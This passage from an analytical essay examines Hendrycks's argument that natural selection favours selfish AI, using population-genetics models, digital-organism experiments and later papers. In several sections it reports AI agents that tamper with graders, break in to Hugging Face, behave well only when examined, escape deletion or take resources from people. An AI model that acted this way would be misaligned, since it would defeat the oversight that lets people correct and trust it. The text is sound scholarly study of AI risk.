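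To support the claim of a faster pace, Hendrycks points out that software could modify itself hundreds or thousands of times an hour. But these modifications lead to selection only when versions differ in success and the more successful one spreads. A coding test can show which of two versions is better in minutes, while a marketing campaign takes weeks and a fraud may stay hidden for years. Selection would therefore act fastest on traits that bring quick success. This helps Hendrycks's case, since the profit from breaking a rule usually arrives before the penalty. The reasoning is the same as in Kaczynski's Proposition 2, applied to a much shorter timescale.

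### How competition weakens human control

Hendrycks expects people to give up control voluntarily and gradually. For example, a company whose AI has written good advertisements from detailed instructions for a year might ask it to devise whole campaigns, and later give it access to a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies that kept checking everything would lose business to those that didn't.

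His military example works the same way. Suppose commanders believe that giving AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, but that holding back while the enemy goes ahead means certain defeat. If they think defeat would destroy their country, they may accept the 10% risk, and so may the commanders on the other side.

Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess by playing against itself, was far stronger and could learn other games, but its reasoning was much harder to follow. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had neither planned nor foreseen. This history is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that they will give up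 obedience, because a system that ignores its user's instructions is usually a worse product, while an opaque one may be better.

Hendrycks concludes that nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection, even though people choose which systems to copy. He does not think it helps to call this artificial selection, as in dog breeding, because a manager who picks the most competitive system to keep the company from failing is passing on market pressure. Boudry and Friederich dispute this and compare AI development to the domestication of animals.

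### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks defines selfishness by behaviour rather than intention. A selfish individual tends to increase the spread of its own information, often at the expense of others, while an altruist reduces its own spread to increase another's. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat them both. The fluke does this without intending anything, and an AI system can be selfish in the same way. His examples of selfish AI systems include a program that puts people out of work by automating their jobs, one that prints "ouch!" and so makes people reluctant to delete it, and one that helps engineers build more capable successors that are harder to understand.

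The definition is broad enough to make the third premise look stronger than it is. Hendrycks also defines fitness as the degree to which a system spreads, so "selection favours selfish systems" comes close to saying that systems that spread will spread. A translation program that people adopt because it translates well promotes its own information as effectively as a parasite does. The claim is worrying only if harming people, or ignoring their interests, gives a system an advantage over its rivals. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, is closer to the point in dispute because it describes selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans.

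Hendrycks's best example of such an advantage concerns side-constraints, which are limits on how a system may pursue its user's goal. One company tells its agent never to break the law. A less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught, or to risk getting caught if the fine would not exceed the profit. The second agent may obey the law nearly all the time, but it has illegal options in addition to all those the first agent has. It therefore does better whenever undetected lawbreaking would be profitable, and other companies then copy it.

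This reasoning works if the agent judges risks well and nobody treats it differently because of its looser rule. Customers may prefer an agent that will not cheat them, in which case an agent with the stricter rule wins more business. Misjudging the risks can also wipe out a whole line of systems if every copy makes the same mistake. In a model from *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), each copy of an agent either does its task or observes a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%. If every copy puts the task first, the lineage disappears the first time the environment rewards conduct, so its chance of lasting 20 generations is about 1%. In models of this type, the lineage with the best long-run growth has 80% of its copies do the task and 20% observe the rule.

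That result depends on a very harsh penalty, since copies that choose the wrong action leave no descendants. If they left at least a quarter as many descendants as copies that chose correctly, the best policy would be for every copy to put the task first. So Hendrycks's example is more convincing where punishment is mild or rare than where one scandal can end a product's use.

There is evidence that AI agents break rules when a test rewards only results. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents directed much of their activity towards understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This shows that the behaviour exists, but Hendrycks's conclusion also requires such agents to spread faster than better-behaved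 ones after people discover the behaviour.

He thinks people often would not find out. Societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations without eliminating them, partly because people inclined to such behaviour restrain themselves when they might be caught. Similarly, Volkswagen installed software that reduced its cars' emissions only during official tests. An AI system that behaved well only when examined would survive the examination, and its traits would persist. Lo and Zhao's model supports part of this argument. In the model, when evaluation is imperfect, penalties have to be strong enough to remove the advantage of self-serving behaviour, but very strong penalties can make evasion more advantageous than genuine compliance.

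In Hendrycks's most extreme scenario, some AI systems can rewrite their own goals and come to value their own spread above everything else. Any system that kept other values would lose ground by spending resources on them. A system would normally have a reason not to make this change, since it would then stop pursuing what it currently values. But if even a few systems made it, by accident or design, they might multiply.

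### Why altruism might not extend to people

Many animals give up something to help others. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for companions that have failed to feed, and sterile worker ants tend the larvae of other ants. Hendrycks considers the usual explanations for this behaviour and argues that the mechanisms they describe would do little to promote cooperation between AI systems and people.

Reciprocity is the exchange of favours, either directly or through a reputation for being helpful. It works only while each side has something to offer. People cooperate with other people but seldom with ravens, and Hendrycks expects highly capable AI systems to cooperate with one another and leave people out. People could offer more than their abilities, since they also own land, power stations and money. But property gives them bargaining power only if they can prevent the AI systems from taking it.

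Kin selection favours help for relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. The biologist William Hamilton expressed the condition as

r·b > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness. For full siblings r is one half, so giving up one offspring pays if a sibling gains more than two. Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version: people share so little of an AI system's information that it would gain nothing in this way from helping them. He adds that people are much more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and cows have not done well out of the relationship. Kinship would instead encourage AI systems to favour one another.

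Group selection works when groups of cooperators outcompete other groups. For it to favour cooperation with people, mixed groups of people and AI systems would have to do better than groups of AI systems alone. Hendrycks doubts they would once people had nothing to contribute. Group selection can also make members hostile to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, often cooperate within their own troop and attack others.

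More intelligent systems might also reason their way to morality. Hendrycks replies that this would protect people only if three conditions hold: moral truths exist and reason can discover them, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems act on them. Even if each condition were independent and 70% likely, the chance of all three holding would be only 34%. To show how the second could fail, he imagines an AI that aims to maximise total pleasure and concludes that digital minds would use space and energy more efficiently than people do.

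These arguments mostly concern a time when AI systems no longer need people. Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity could work before then. He suggests prolonging that period by making the systems' reproduction depend on people, but expects selection to eventually produce systems that get around this dependence.

### Cowen's complaint and the models that followed

Hendrycks makes his case almost entirely in words. The economist Tyler Cowen complained about this in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are both full of formal models, and asked why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80%, had not built one.

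Cowen wanted any such model to include people's preferences and the contracts they can offer AI systems. At least early on, he argued, people reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, and most people do not look for ruthless assistants. People can also offer AI systems contracts that reward good work, as employers do. A system that did no work would lose investment, which is itself a form of selection. Cowen also complained that Hendrycks's discussion of incentives relied on odd anecdotes, including one about a dog in Paris that pushed children into the Seine because people gave it a steak each time it rescued one.

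The complaint is fair, because Hendrycks names forces that push in opposite directions, including customers' wish for useful products and the advantages of deceiving them. Without a model, it is hard to tell which would be stronger. But Cowen's first point does not settle the question either, because a system can please people without being good for them.

Economists have since built models of the kind Cowen asked for. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, study profit-maximising firms that use AI both to make goods and to make more AI. In their model, machines that distort production in favour of machines can displace those that produce efficiently. The ability of market competition to prevent this depends crucially on how transparent the AI systems are.

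Lo and Zhao address Cowen's first point more directly, since people in their model help to decide which systems reproduce. Copies of an AI model share infrastructure, so a single failure can disable many of them at once. Helping people slows a lineage's growth in ordinary times, but it saves the lineage after a disaster if people restore the systems that helped them before others. Selection can therefore favour a mixture of helpful and self-serving behaviour.

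This effect requires people to direct their support specifically to the AI systems that help them. If AI makes people richer and they then support all AI systems equally, systems that contributed nothing benefit as much as those that helped. Lo and Zhao compare the accuracy of this targeting to relatedness in Hamilton's rule. In both cases, the benefits of helping return to lineages that help, so the lack of kinship between people and AI is a weaker obstacle to cooperation than Hendrycks suggests.

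But the arrangement is fragile. Below a certain accuracy, selection favours no helpfulness at all. Systems that can repair themselves need the insurance less, and if AI systems become more numerous, each can expect a smaller share of human help. People may also leave others to check AI systems, since everyone benefits from the results. Even if selection continues to favour some helpfulness, the amount may be too small for people to survive. If AI systems cannot restore themselves, however, they cannot drive the human population to zero in this model, because a shrinking human population leaves them more vulnerable to failures. On this analysis, Hendrycks is right to emphasise AI's dependence on people, but while it lasts, the outcome depends on which systems people choose to help.

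### Evolvable AI

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a related warning, *Evolvable AI*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. They think such systems may soon emerge from current trends, which is more cautious than Hendrycks's view that selection is already at work.

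They distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. Programmers have done this since the 1960s with genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary candidate solutions to a problem and keep the best. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment without anyone setting a standard. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* recounts one of their examples, Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved, followed by parasites of the parasites. Tierra shows that exploitation can evolve among programs that nobody designed for it, although these programs lived in a sealed environment and did not have to satisfy customers.

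Three things could make AI evolve faster than organisms do. An AI system could pass on what it has learned, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit the strength gained from the work. It could design improvements to its successors instead of relying on random mutations. It could also copy working parts from unrelated systems, as bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from other species. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* suggests that a language model could predict which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find and incorporate the code for them.

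Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, endorse treating fine-tuned models, merged models and adapters (small add-ons that modify a trained model) as genetic material. They propose checking AI systems for autonomous copying, lasting inheritance, sources of variation, selection pressures and access to the outside world. This would be a stricter test than Hendrycks's, which counts almost any resemblance between successive systems as retention.

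*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) works out how inherited learning and self-directed search would affect the speed of evolution. With selection alone, a population adapts only as fast as individuals that already behave well can multiply, which can take arbitrarily long if they start out rare. With inherited learning, the others can improve too. Systems that also generate and test variants of themselves adapt fastest, provided learning is effective enough. But if they test the variants against the wrong standard, more search only brings them to the wrong behaviour sooner. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly.

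Faster evolution therefore doesn't necessarily mean stronger selection for selfishness. The more a system's traits come from learning and design, the more they depend on what guides that process, which could be people's tests or the system's own goals. With good tests, developers could remove selfish traits as quickly as selection added them.

Müller and colleagues expect danger before AI reaches human-level intelligence, which they regard as an arbitrary threshold. They think the point at which AI becomes complex enough to evolve further complexity may matter more. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. It adds that AI systems and people share resources, so an efficient self-replicator would eventually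 divert some that people need to survive.

The rabies virus shows that a replicator can be dangerous without being clever. But the virus evolved through a very long history of selection in living hosts, and an AI system would need a comparable history or a substitute, such as learning or borrowed code. The point about resources depends on people failing to stop the replicator while it is still small.

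Attempts to stop AI systems from reproducing could make them harder to stop. Imperfect control selects for the ability to escape it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a runaway program has a million copies, and one in 10,000 has a heritable ability that gives it a 50% chance of surviving each attempt to delete it. Each attempt removes 99% of the other copies. After three attempts, about 93% of the remaining copies would have the ability. Fewer than 15 copies would remain in total, though, so imperfect control could still work if people deleted those before they multiplied. The authors want humans to have complete, centralised control over AI reproduction.

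They also doubt that breeding AI would stay as safe as breeding animals. Farmers selected for traits, such as milk yield, that do not affect their ability to control an animal. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people can control animals because they have more of it. This contrast is a little overstated, because farmers also bred animals to be tame, and developers can select for obedience as well as ability, although obedience is harder to test in a system that can recognise the test.

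### Many fast competitors or a few slow ones

Hendrycks says that fast adaptation, a large and varied population, or intense competition would each be enough to make selection on AI systems strong, so anyone who expects it to be weak has to argue against all three. Kaczynski's global systems are few and slow to adapt, but they compete fiercely, so by Hendrycks's criteria selection among them could still be strong. Kaczynski's claim about small numbers implies that fierce competition is not enough, at least to produce restraint. This disagreement matters little for AI agents, because Hendrycks expects them to be numerous and to adapt quickly as well as compete.

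The two accounts of selection could also both hold at once. A few slow-moving states and companies might each run large numbers of fast-changing AI agents. Selection inside a company could then favour agents that produce quick gains but harm the company in the long run, while selection among companies would be too slow to replace the ones that suffered. The companies would have to notice and correct the problem themselves. The size and variety of the agent population would depend on whether copies of the same model count as separate competitors.

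Hendrycks is more hopeful than Kaczynski about stopping the process. He does not think unrestrained evolution would be good even for AI systems, which could end up in perpetual conflict with one another. He urges companies and nations to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to end competitive pressure, but Kaczynski thinks such agreements would not last. Having more competitors would strengthen selection among AI systems and also make it harder for their developers to reach an agreement.

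## How the number of competitors limits what selection can do

Population genetics can quantify the claim that selection works poorly among a few competitors. The simplest tool is the Moran process, which the statistician Patrick Moran proposed in 1958. It starts with a fixed number of competitors, N, that are identical except that one carries a new variant. At each step, one competitor reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its copy replaces another competitor picked at random. This repeats until the variant dies out or reaches fixation, meaning that every competitor carries it.

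### The chance that a new variant takes over

Adlam and Nowak (2014), in *Universality of Fixation Probabilities in Randomly Structured Populations*, give the probability of fixation as

ρ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

Here ρ is the probability that descendants of the one new variant eventually replace all others, and r = 1 + s is the variant's fitness divided by that of its rivals, where s is the selection coefficient. The formula does not apply to a neutral variant (r = 1). In that case ρ = 1/N, because each of the N equally fit competitors has the same chance of becoming the ancestor of the whole population.

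The table compares 50 competitors, a number in the range Kaczynski expects for global systems, with a million.

| Relative fitness of the variant (r) | Chance of takeover, N = 50 | Chance of takeover, N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (10% worse) | 0.06% | practically zero |
| 0.99 (1% worse) | 1.5% | practically zero |
| 1 (neutral) | 2% | 0.0001% |
| 1.01 (1% better) | 2.5% | 1% |
| 1.1 (10% better) | 9.2% | 9.1% |
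| 1.5 (50% better) | 33% | 33% |

Among 50 competitors, a 1% improvement is only a little more likely to take over than a change that makes no difference, and an equally harmful change is only a little less likely to. If harmful changes of this size arise more than about 1.6 times as often as helpful ones, more of the harmful ones will take over. In a population of a million, the 1% improvement still fails 99 times in 100, because it usually dies out by bad luck while only a few individuals carry it. But it is about 9,900 times as likely to take over as a neutral change, and an equally harmful change has no realistic chance. A 50% advantage succeeds a third of the time in either population.

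The pattern depends on the product of N and s. For a small advantage, the formula's numerator is about s and its denominator is about 1 − e^(−Ns). When Ns is much smaller than 1, the denominator is about Ns, so s cancels and leaves 1/N, the same chance a neutral variant has. When Ns is much larger than 1, the denominator is about 1, and the chance of takeover is about s however many competitors there are. Selection therefore works reliably only on differences larger than about 1/N, which is 2% among 50 competitors and one part in a million among a million. The shift between the two cases is gradual, and a 2% improvement among 50 competitors has a 3.1% chance of takeover, roughly one and a half times that of a neutral change.

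The geneticist Motoo Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, reached a similar result by another route. He treated a variant's share of the population as a quantity that moves continuously, with selection pushing it steadily in one direction while chance jostles it both ways, much as a particle diffuses through a flowing liquid. For a single new mutation in a population of N organisms with two copies of each gene, he found

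U = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

The probability that a new mutation spreads to the whole population is about 2s for an advantageous mutation in a large population and 1/(2N) for a neutral one, where s is the mutation's selective advantage and N is the population size. The Moran process gives s instead of 2s because individuals vary more in their number of offspring in that model, which makes drift stronger.

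Biologists allow for such differences by using the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population with as much drift as the real one. Michael Lynch (2018), in *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features*, puts typical values at about 100,000 for many-celled organisms and about a billion for bacteria, and notes that they are usually far below the number of individuals that reproduce. Kaczynski's comparison between dozens of global systems and several million mammals uses head counts, so it overstates the contrast, though an effective population of 100,000 is still 2,000 times as large as a population of 50 global systems.

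### Precautions against collapse and gains in power

Suppose one of 50 states adopts a precaution that cuts its risk of collapse from 1% a year to 0.5%. Its chance of surviving the year rises from 99% to 99.5%. If each year is one round of competition, the precaution gives the state a selective advantage of about s = 0.005. The precaution would have a 2.25% chance of spreading to all 50 states, compared with 2% for a neutral change, such as a new flag design. In a population of a million, the same precaution would be about 5,000 times as likely to spread as a neutral change. A larger advantage can matter even among 50 states. If a change made a state 50% more powerful, and therefore 50% more likely to replace a rival, it would have a 33% chance of spreading to all of them.

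Large and immediate advantages therefore still tend to spread when there are few competitors, while small advantages, including many that would help only in the long run, spread or disappear mostly by chance. This is a more precise version of Kaczynski's statement that selection among global systems is inefficient. It supports him on an important point, because fifty states could not be expected to acquire a set of modest safeguards just because states without them collapsed slightly more often.

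The figure of 0.005 depends on the length of a round, though. In the Moran process, a round is the time it takes for the number of replacements to equal the number of competitors. If the typical state lasts ten years before another replaces it, the precaution gives an advantage of about 5% per round and has about a 5% chance of spreading to all 50 states. If only collapse removes states, the precaution doubles a state's expected lifetime, so r is 2 and the chance of spreading to all 50 is one half.

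So selection among a few systems fails to favour protection against collapse mainly when rivals displace one another much more often than they collapse. Kaczynski's forest kingdoms are an example, since conquest removes the careful kingdoms long before the forests run out. Where collapse is the main danger, selection can favour precautions even among 50 systems, but it is extremely slow. In the case with r = 2, a successful precaution would take about 1,500 years on average to reach every state.

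Precautions have another handicap because they help only in a crisis and are a burden the rest of the time. Kimura worked out what happens when a variant's advantage fluctuates from one generation to the next. If the fluctuations are mild, a new variant's chance of taking over a large population falls from twice its average advantage to twice that average minus the variance. Stronger fluctuations can eliminate a variant that is better on average. In one of his examples, the average advantage is a tenth of the variance, and a variant that already makes up 1% of a very large population has only about a 3% chance of taking over. Having more competitors evens out the luck of individuals, but it doesn't help against bad years that hit every carrier of the variant at once, so even a million states would have this problem.

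### The supply of variants and the number of rounds

A variant can spread only after some competitor has produced it, and a small population produces fewer variants, as in the earlier example of the eye. If each of N competitors produces a given variant with probability u in each round, the variant arises on average N·u times per round, and N·u·ρ of those occurrences go on to take over.

Suppose u is one in a thousand. Among 50 competitors, a 50% improvement would arise and take over about once every 60 rounds. A 1% improvement would do so about once every 790 rounds, a neutral change once every 1,000, and a change that makes things 1% worse once every 1,300. The group would accumulate small improvements only slightly faster than neutral changes. In a population of a million, the 1% improvement would arise a thousand times in every round, and about ten of those copies would be lucky enough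 to become established.

Population size does not affect how fast neutral changes become fixed. A large population produces more of them, but each has a proportionally smaller chance of becoming fixed. Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues explain in *Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate* that such changes become fixed at the same rate as they arise in an individual. A small population therefore keeps changing as fast as ever, but the changes no longer tend to be improvements.

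The number of rounds matters as much as the number of competitors. At one round a decade, 790 rounds would take 7,900 years and produce a single 1% improvement. The mechanisms that keep a mammal's cells from competing must have needed many successive steps. Fifty systems that go through 100 rounds make 5,000 trials, while a species with a million members makes 200 times as many in one generation. Kaczynski's comparison is strongest on this point, because a few slow-moving systems would try out very few designs even if every useful step brought an advantage large enough to remove the problem of drift.

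The result depends heavily on u, and nobody knows what u is for a state or a company. Organisations may produce useful variants much more often than genes do, especially if they deliberately search for them. If u were one in ten instead of one in a thousand, the wait for a 50% improvement among 50 competitors would fall from 60 rounds to less than one. But if harmful changes became more common by the same factor, the wait for one would fall in the same proportion. More variation therefore helps a small population mainly when something other than selection steers the variation towards improvements.

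### The drift barrier

Lynch used the 1/N rule to explain why organisms are not better made. As a trait approaches perfection, each further refinement is usually worth less than the one before. Eventually the next refinement is worth less than one divided by the effective population size, so selection can no longer spread it reliably, and slightly worse variants spread as fast as better ones. The trait stops improving at this point, called the drift barrier, which is further from perfection in smaller populations.

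Mutation rates are the standard test of the idea. Mutations do more harm than good on the whole, so selection should generally favour copying DNA more accurately. *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* (2012) reports that species with larger effective populations tend to have lower mutation rates. Lafond and colleagues give figures of about 12 mutations per billion DNA letters per generation in humans and about 0.008 in *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism, a roughly 1,600-fold difference.

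Biologists disagree about how much of this pattern drift explains. Lafond and colleagues describe the drift barrier as the dominant theory, but say that it leaves a substantial part of the variation unexplained and that other differences between species could be confounding the comparison. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* finds that the theory fits the contrast between single-celled organisms and vertebrates, but less clearly fits the differences among mammals. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* challenges the theory more seriously by arguing that selection itself can keep the mutation rate from falling. Harmful mutations favour more accurate copying, but beneficial mutations favour less accurate copying, and accuracy may take extra time and energy. Lafond and colleagues also describe a yeast experiment in which deleting a single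 gene cut the mutation rate by 42%. If deleting one gene can lower the rate that much, drift is unlikely to be the only reason yeast has kept the higher rate.

The dispute is about whether drift is what stops mutation rates from falling further. It does not affect the mathematical result that selection cannot reliably promote an advantage much smaller than 1/N. The drift barrier limits how far selection alone can refine a trait, and a trait can fall well short of that limit for other reasons.

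Lynch's 2018 paper describes where a population will tend to be found after a very long time, rather than whether one variant takes over. In his model of the traits of cells, the probability of finding the population in a given state is proportional to

(the probability under mutation and drift alone) × (mean fitness)^(2Nₑ)

where Nₑ is the effective population size. With an effective size of 50, the exponent is 100. A state that is 1% fitter than another then becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to it as it would be without selection. With an effective size of 100,000, the same 1% multiplies the odds by a number with 865 digits.

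As a rough illustration, suppose an organisation can be careless in ten ways for every way it can be careful, and that being careful gives it a 1% selective advantage. A population of 50 would be careful only about a fifth of the time, while a population of 100,000 would be careful practically always. Any delicate mechanism could plausibly have an imbalance like this. Lafond and colleagues make the same point about the genes that protect DNA, which mutations can disable in many ways but repair in only a few. Weak selection therefore makes complex safeguards hard to keep as well as hard to acquire.

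Lynch also concludes that species under identical selection can diverge considerably through mutation and drift. If the same is true of a few great powers, we cannot assume that every peculiarity of a surviving power helped it survive.

### Experiments with digital organisms

Complex traits evolve too slowly for biologists to test in animals how population size affects their evolution. LaBar and Adami (2016), in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, therefore used Avida, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves with occasional errors. The programs compete for processor time, and a program gets more of it if it can carry out any of nine logical operations, which count as its traits. LaBar and Adami started each population with a minimal program of 15 instructions that could only copy itself. They ran 100 populations at each of four sizes,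 from 10 to 10,000 programs, for 250,000 generations, and later added sizes from 20 to 90.

Populations of ten evolved a median of four traits, more than populations of any other size. Populations of 1,000 and 10,000 evolved a median of one, and those of every size from 20 to 100 evolved a median of none.

The smallest populations did well because selection in them was so weak. Inserting an extra instruction into a very short program usually kills it or slows it down. In a population of ten, a program with a mildly harmful insertion could still take over by luck, and later mutations sometimes turned the extra material into something useful. Biologists call this crossing a fitness valley, because the population becomes less fit before it becomes fitter. The populations of 10,000 produced so many variants that they found rare insertions that were useful immediately. In populations between these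 sizes, selection was too strong for them to cross the valley, and they produced too few variants to find the rare useful insertions.

However, 47 of the 100 populations of ten died out after harmful mutations accumulated in their growing programs. Only one population of 20 died out, and none with 30 or more did. LaBar and Adami left the extinct populations out of their averages, so the median of four traits describes only the survivors. When deletions were nine times as common as insertions, as they tend to be in bacteria, only one of the populations of ten died out, but the small populations no longer evolved more traits, and only the largest populations had a median above zero.

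The populations most relevant to Kaczynski's argument have between a few dozen and about a hundred members, and populations of that size produced the least innovation in the original experiment. The exact range is only a rough guide, because LaBar and Adami attribute it to how damaging insertions are in very short programs, where even the survivable ones lower fitness by 10% to 90%. They expect larger populations to benefit from drift where changes do less damage, as in *E. coli*, where an insertion lowers fitness by 1% to 3%. If a typical reorganisation initially weakens a state by 2%, 50 states might cross fitness valleys that a million could not.

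In *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, LaBar and Adami (2017) later tested which designs small populations can keep. They evolved 100 populations of 100 programs and 100 populations of 10,000 for 100,000 generations. The small populations ended up less fit, with a median fitness of 1.85 times the ancestor's, compared with 2.05 times for the large ones. LaBar and Adami then put programs from both groups into populations of 50, where drift is strong, for 1,000 generations. Programs from the large populations lost a median of 6% of their fitness, compared with 1% for those from the small populations.

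The difference came from the mutations each design was exposed to. In programs from large populations, 31% of all possible single mutations reduced fitness by less than 5%, compared with 11% in programs from small populations. A small population cannot remove slightly harmful mutations, so it cannot keep a design that depends on many fine adjustments. It ends up with designs in which a mutation tends either to have no effect or to do so much damage that selection removes it at once. When LaBar and Adami blocked all harmful mutations, the small populations also reached 2.05, so most of their shortfall seems to have come from failing to keep improvements rather than failing to find them.

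Their mathematical model estimates the population size below which this kind of sturdiness wins. In the simplest version, one design is fitter but reached by two small steps, and the other is less fit by a margin ε but reached by one large step. Small populations settle on the sturdier design if they have fewer members than

N_crit = 1 + ln(1/κ) / (2ε)

where κ is the share of mutations that are beneficial divided by their average benefit. With κ = 0.01 and a sturdy design that is 5% less fit, the critical size is about 47. If the sturdy design is only 1% less fit, it is about 231.

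These experiments suggest that a small population will have cruder designs than a large one, but that those designs may better withstand the slight accidental damage to designs that small populations suffer. This complicates the idea that a few competitors must be badly adapted. However, this sturdiness would not help a state survive a war or a financial crisis unless the same features happened to protect it against those too.

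### Crude ruthlessness and cheap restraint

Kaczynski's argument requires selection to be strong enough to eliminate restraint but too weak to build it, and the fixation formula shows when both can be true. Among 50 competitors, restraint that lowers fitness by 10% per round has about one chance in 1,700 of taking over, so selection removes it. Restraint that lowers fitness by 1% has a 1.5% chance, not far below the 2% chance of a neutral change. Among a million competitors, even restraint that lowers fitness by only 1% would have almost no chance.

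With few competitors, selection is therefore too weak to eliminate restraint that is only a slight disadvantage, just as it is too weak to favor restraint that helps. Kaczynski's argument works for sacrifices that seriously weaken a power against its rivals, such as giving up its main weapon or fuel while the others keep theirs. It is much weaker for precautions that are only a small disadvantage, which might include hotlines between governments or spare capacity in an electricity grid. When there are only a few systems, chance could largely determine whether they keep such precautions, and selection would not stop people from adopting them for other reasons.

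Disadvantages build up over a round just as benefits do. A policy that slows a state's growth by 1% a year leaves it about 26% behind after 30 years. If a round lasts that long, selection among 50 states would act strongly against the policy. A precaution counts as minor here if it sets a state back by less than about 2% in total over the time it takes for competitors to replace one another.

Selection among a few dozen systems could not refine deception or manipulation any better than it could refine cooperation. This counts against Kaczynski's Proposition 1, which predicts ever more subtle and sophisticated means of survival and propagation. Selection could still spread blunt methods that bring large advantages, such as conquest or taking over a rival's resources. If the small-numbers claim is right, we should expect global systems to be crude competitors, with some wasteful habits and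 some harmless ones that selection never removed.

Global systems might have inherited more sophisticated methods from a time when their ancestors were small and numerous. But once few competitors remained, selection would no longer preserve the finer details of those methods, which would tend to decay unless people or machines deliberately maintained them. Any finely adapted ruthlessness would be more likely to evolve where Hendrycks expects it, among large numbers of AI agents. If there are millions of agents and they actually compete as separate variants, advantages far below 1% could spread among them.

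### How states and companies depart from the model

In the Moran process, every death makes room for an exact copy of a competitor. But states rarely die, and a company that buys a rival does not always turn it into a copy of itself. Competitors can also imitate a successful policy without replacing anyone. Imitation could make a round much shorter, since an accounting method can spread through an industry in a few years while the companies stay the same. But imitators may copy the wrong feature, which lowers the fidelity of inheritance.

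Competitors in the model are also the same size. If real competitors differ in size, their number is a weaker guide to the strength of drift, because the outcome depends mostly on what happens to the few largest. A trait's starting share also matters. A variant that starts with 25 of 50 equal competitors has about a 44% chance of taking over even if it is 1% worse than the alternative. Similarly, a power that controls half the world's resources could spread habits that had nothing to do with its success.

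Another assumption is that r stays the same however common a variant becomes. That is reasonable for a better engine but not for restraint in an arms race. A state that disarms alone may be conquered, but if all its rivals disarm too, it saves money and loses no security. The fitness of restraint depends on how many others practise it, and a treaty or a threat of punishment can turn it from a disadvantage into an advantage. No single value of r can represent this, so the figures above apply to each state's choice only while the other states' behaviour is fixed.

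The chance of takeover can also depend on which competitors can replace which. In the basic model, any competitor can replace any other. Adlam and Nowak studied networks in which each can replace only certain others. They proved that for a broad class of large random networks, the chance of takeover is close to what the basic formula gives, and their simulations of networks with tight clusters and short connections gave similar results. But smaller random networks tended to suppress selection, so the formula may be least reliable for the small numbers of competitors that Kaczynski has in mind.

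Some networks depart completely from the basic formula. If one member influences everyone else, directly or through others, and nobody influences it, a variant can take over only by starting with that member, so its chance is 1/N however good or bad it is. If every country copied a single leading power that copied nobody, selection would not improve what they copied. Some star-shaped networks instead make even a slightly better variant almost certain to take over. Selection among a few dozen systems that exchanged ideas through a suitable hub could therefore pick out small advantages whose spread would be left to chance under the basic formula.

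Finally, the model keeps N constant. It assumes that a new competitor immediately replaces any that fails, and that one failure never causes another. The formula therefore doesn't cover Kaczynski's separate argument that the breakdown of one global system could bring down the rest. It also doesn't cover growth in the number of competitors, for example when an empire breaks into a dozen states. If N rises from 50 to 600 in this way, the smallest advantage that selection can reliably promote falls from about 2% to less than 0.2%.

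## Which systems are being counted: states, companies, models or copies

The number of competitors limits what selection can do, and that number depends on what we count as a competitor. There are about two hundred states but a great many running programs, so two writers can agree on the theory and still disagree about how strong selection will be.

States are the easiest to count. The United Nations has 193 members, and adding its observers and a few disputed territories brings the total to roughly Kaczynski's figure of two hundred. The number of large multinational companies depends on an arbitrary cut-off, and *Fortune* magazine's Global 500 could just as legitimately have listed 50 or 5,000. Perhaps ten companies train AI models close to the most capable ones, although this number depends on how close a model must be to count.

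Published AI models are far more numerous. Hugging Face, their largest public repository, hosted over 300,000 in August 2023, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). About two years later, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million.

Running AI agents are hard to count even in principle. An agent may last only seconds, and the total depends on whether an agent that stops and restarts counts as the same one. The OpenAI evaluation that Lo and Zhao describe had about 1,200 agents, several times the number of states.

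| Unit | Approximate number (N) | 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| Companies training frontier AI models | 10 | 10% |
| States | 200 | 0.5% |
| Largest multinationals (Global 500) | 500 | 0.2% |
| Models on Hugging Face | 1,860,000 | 0.00005% |

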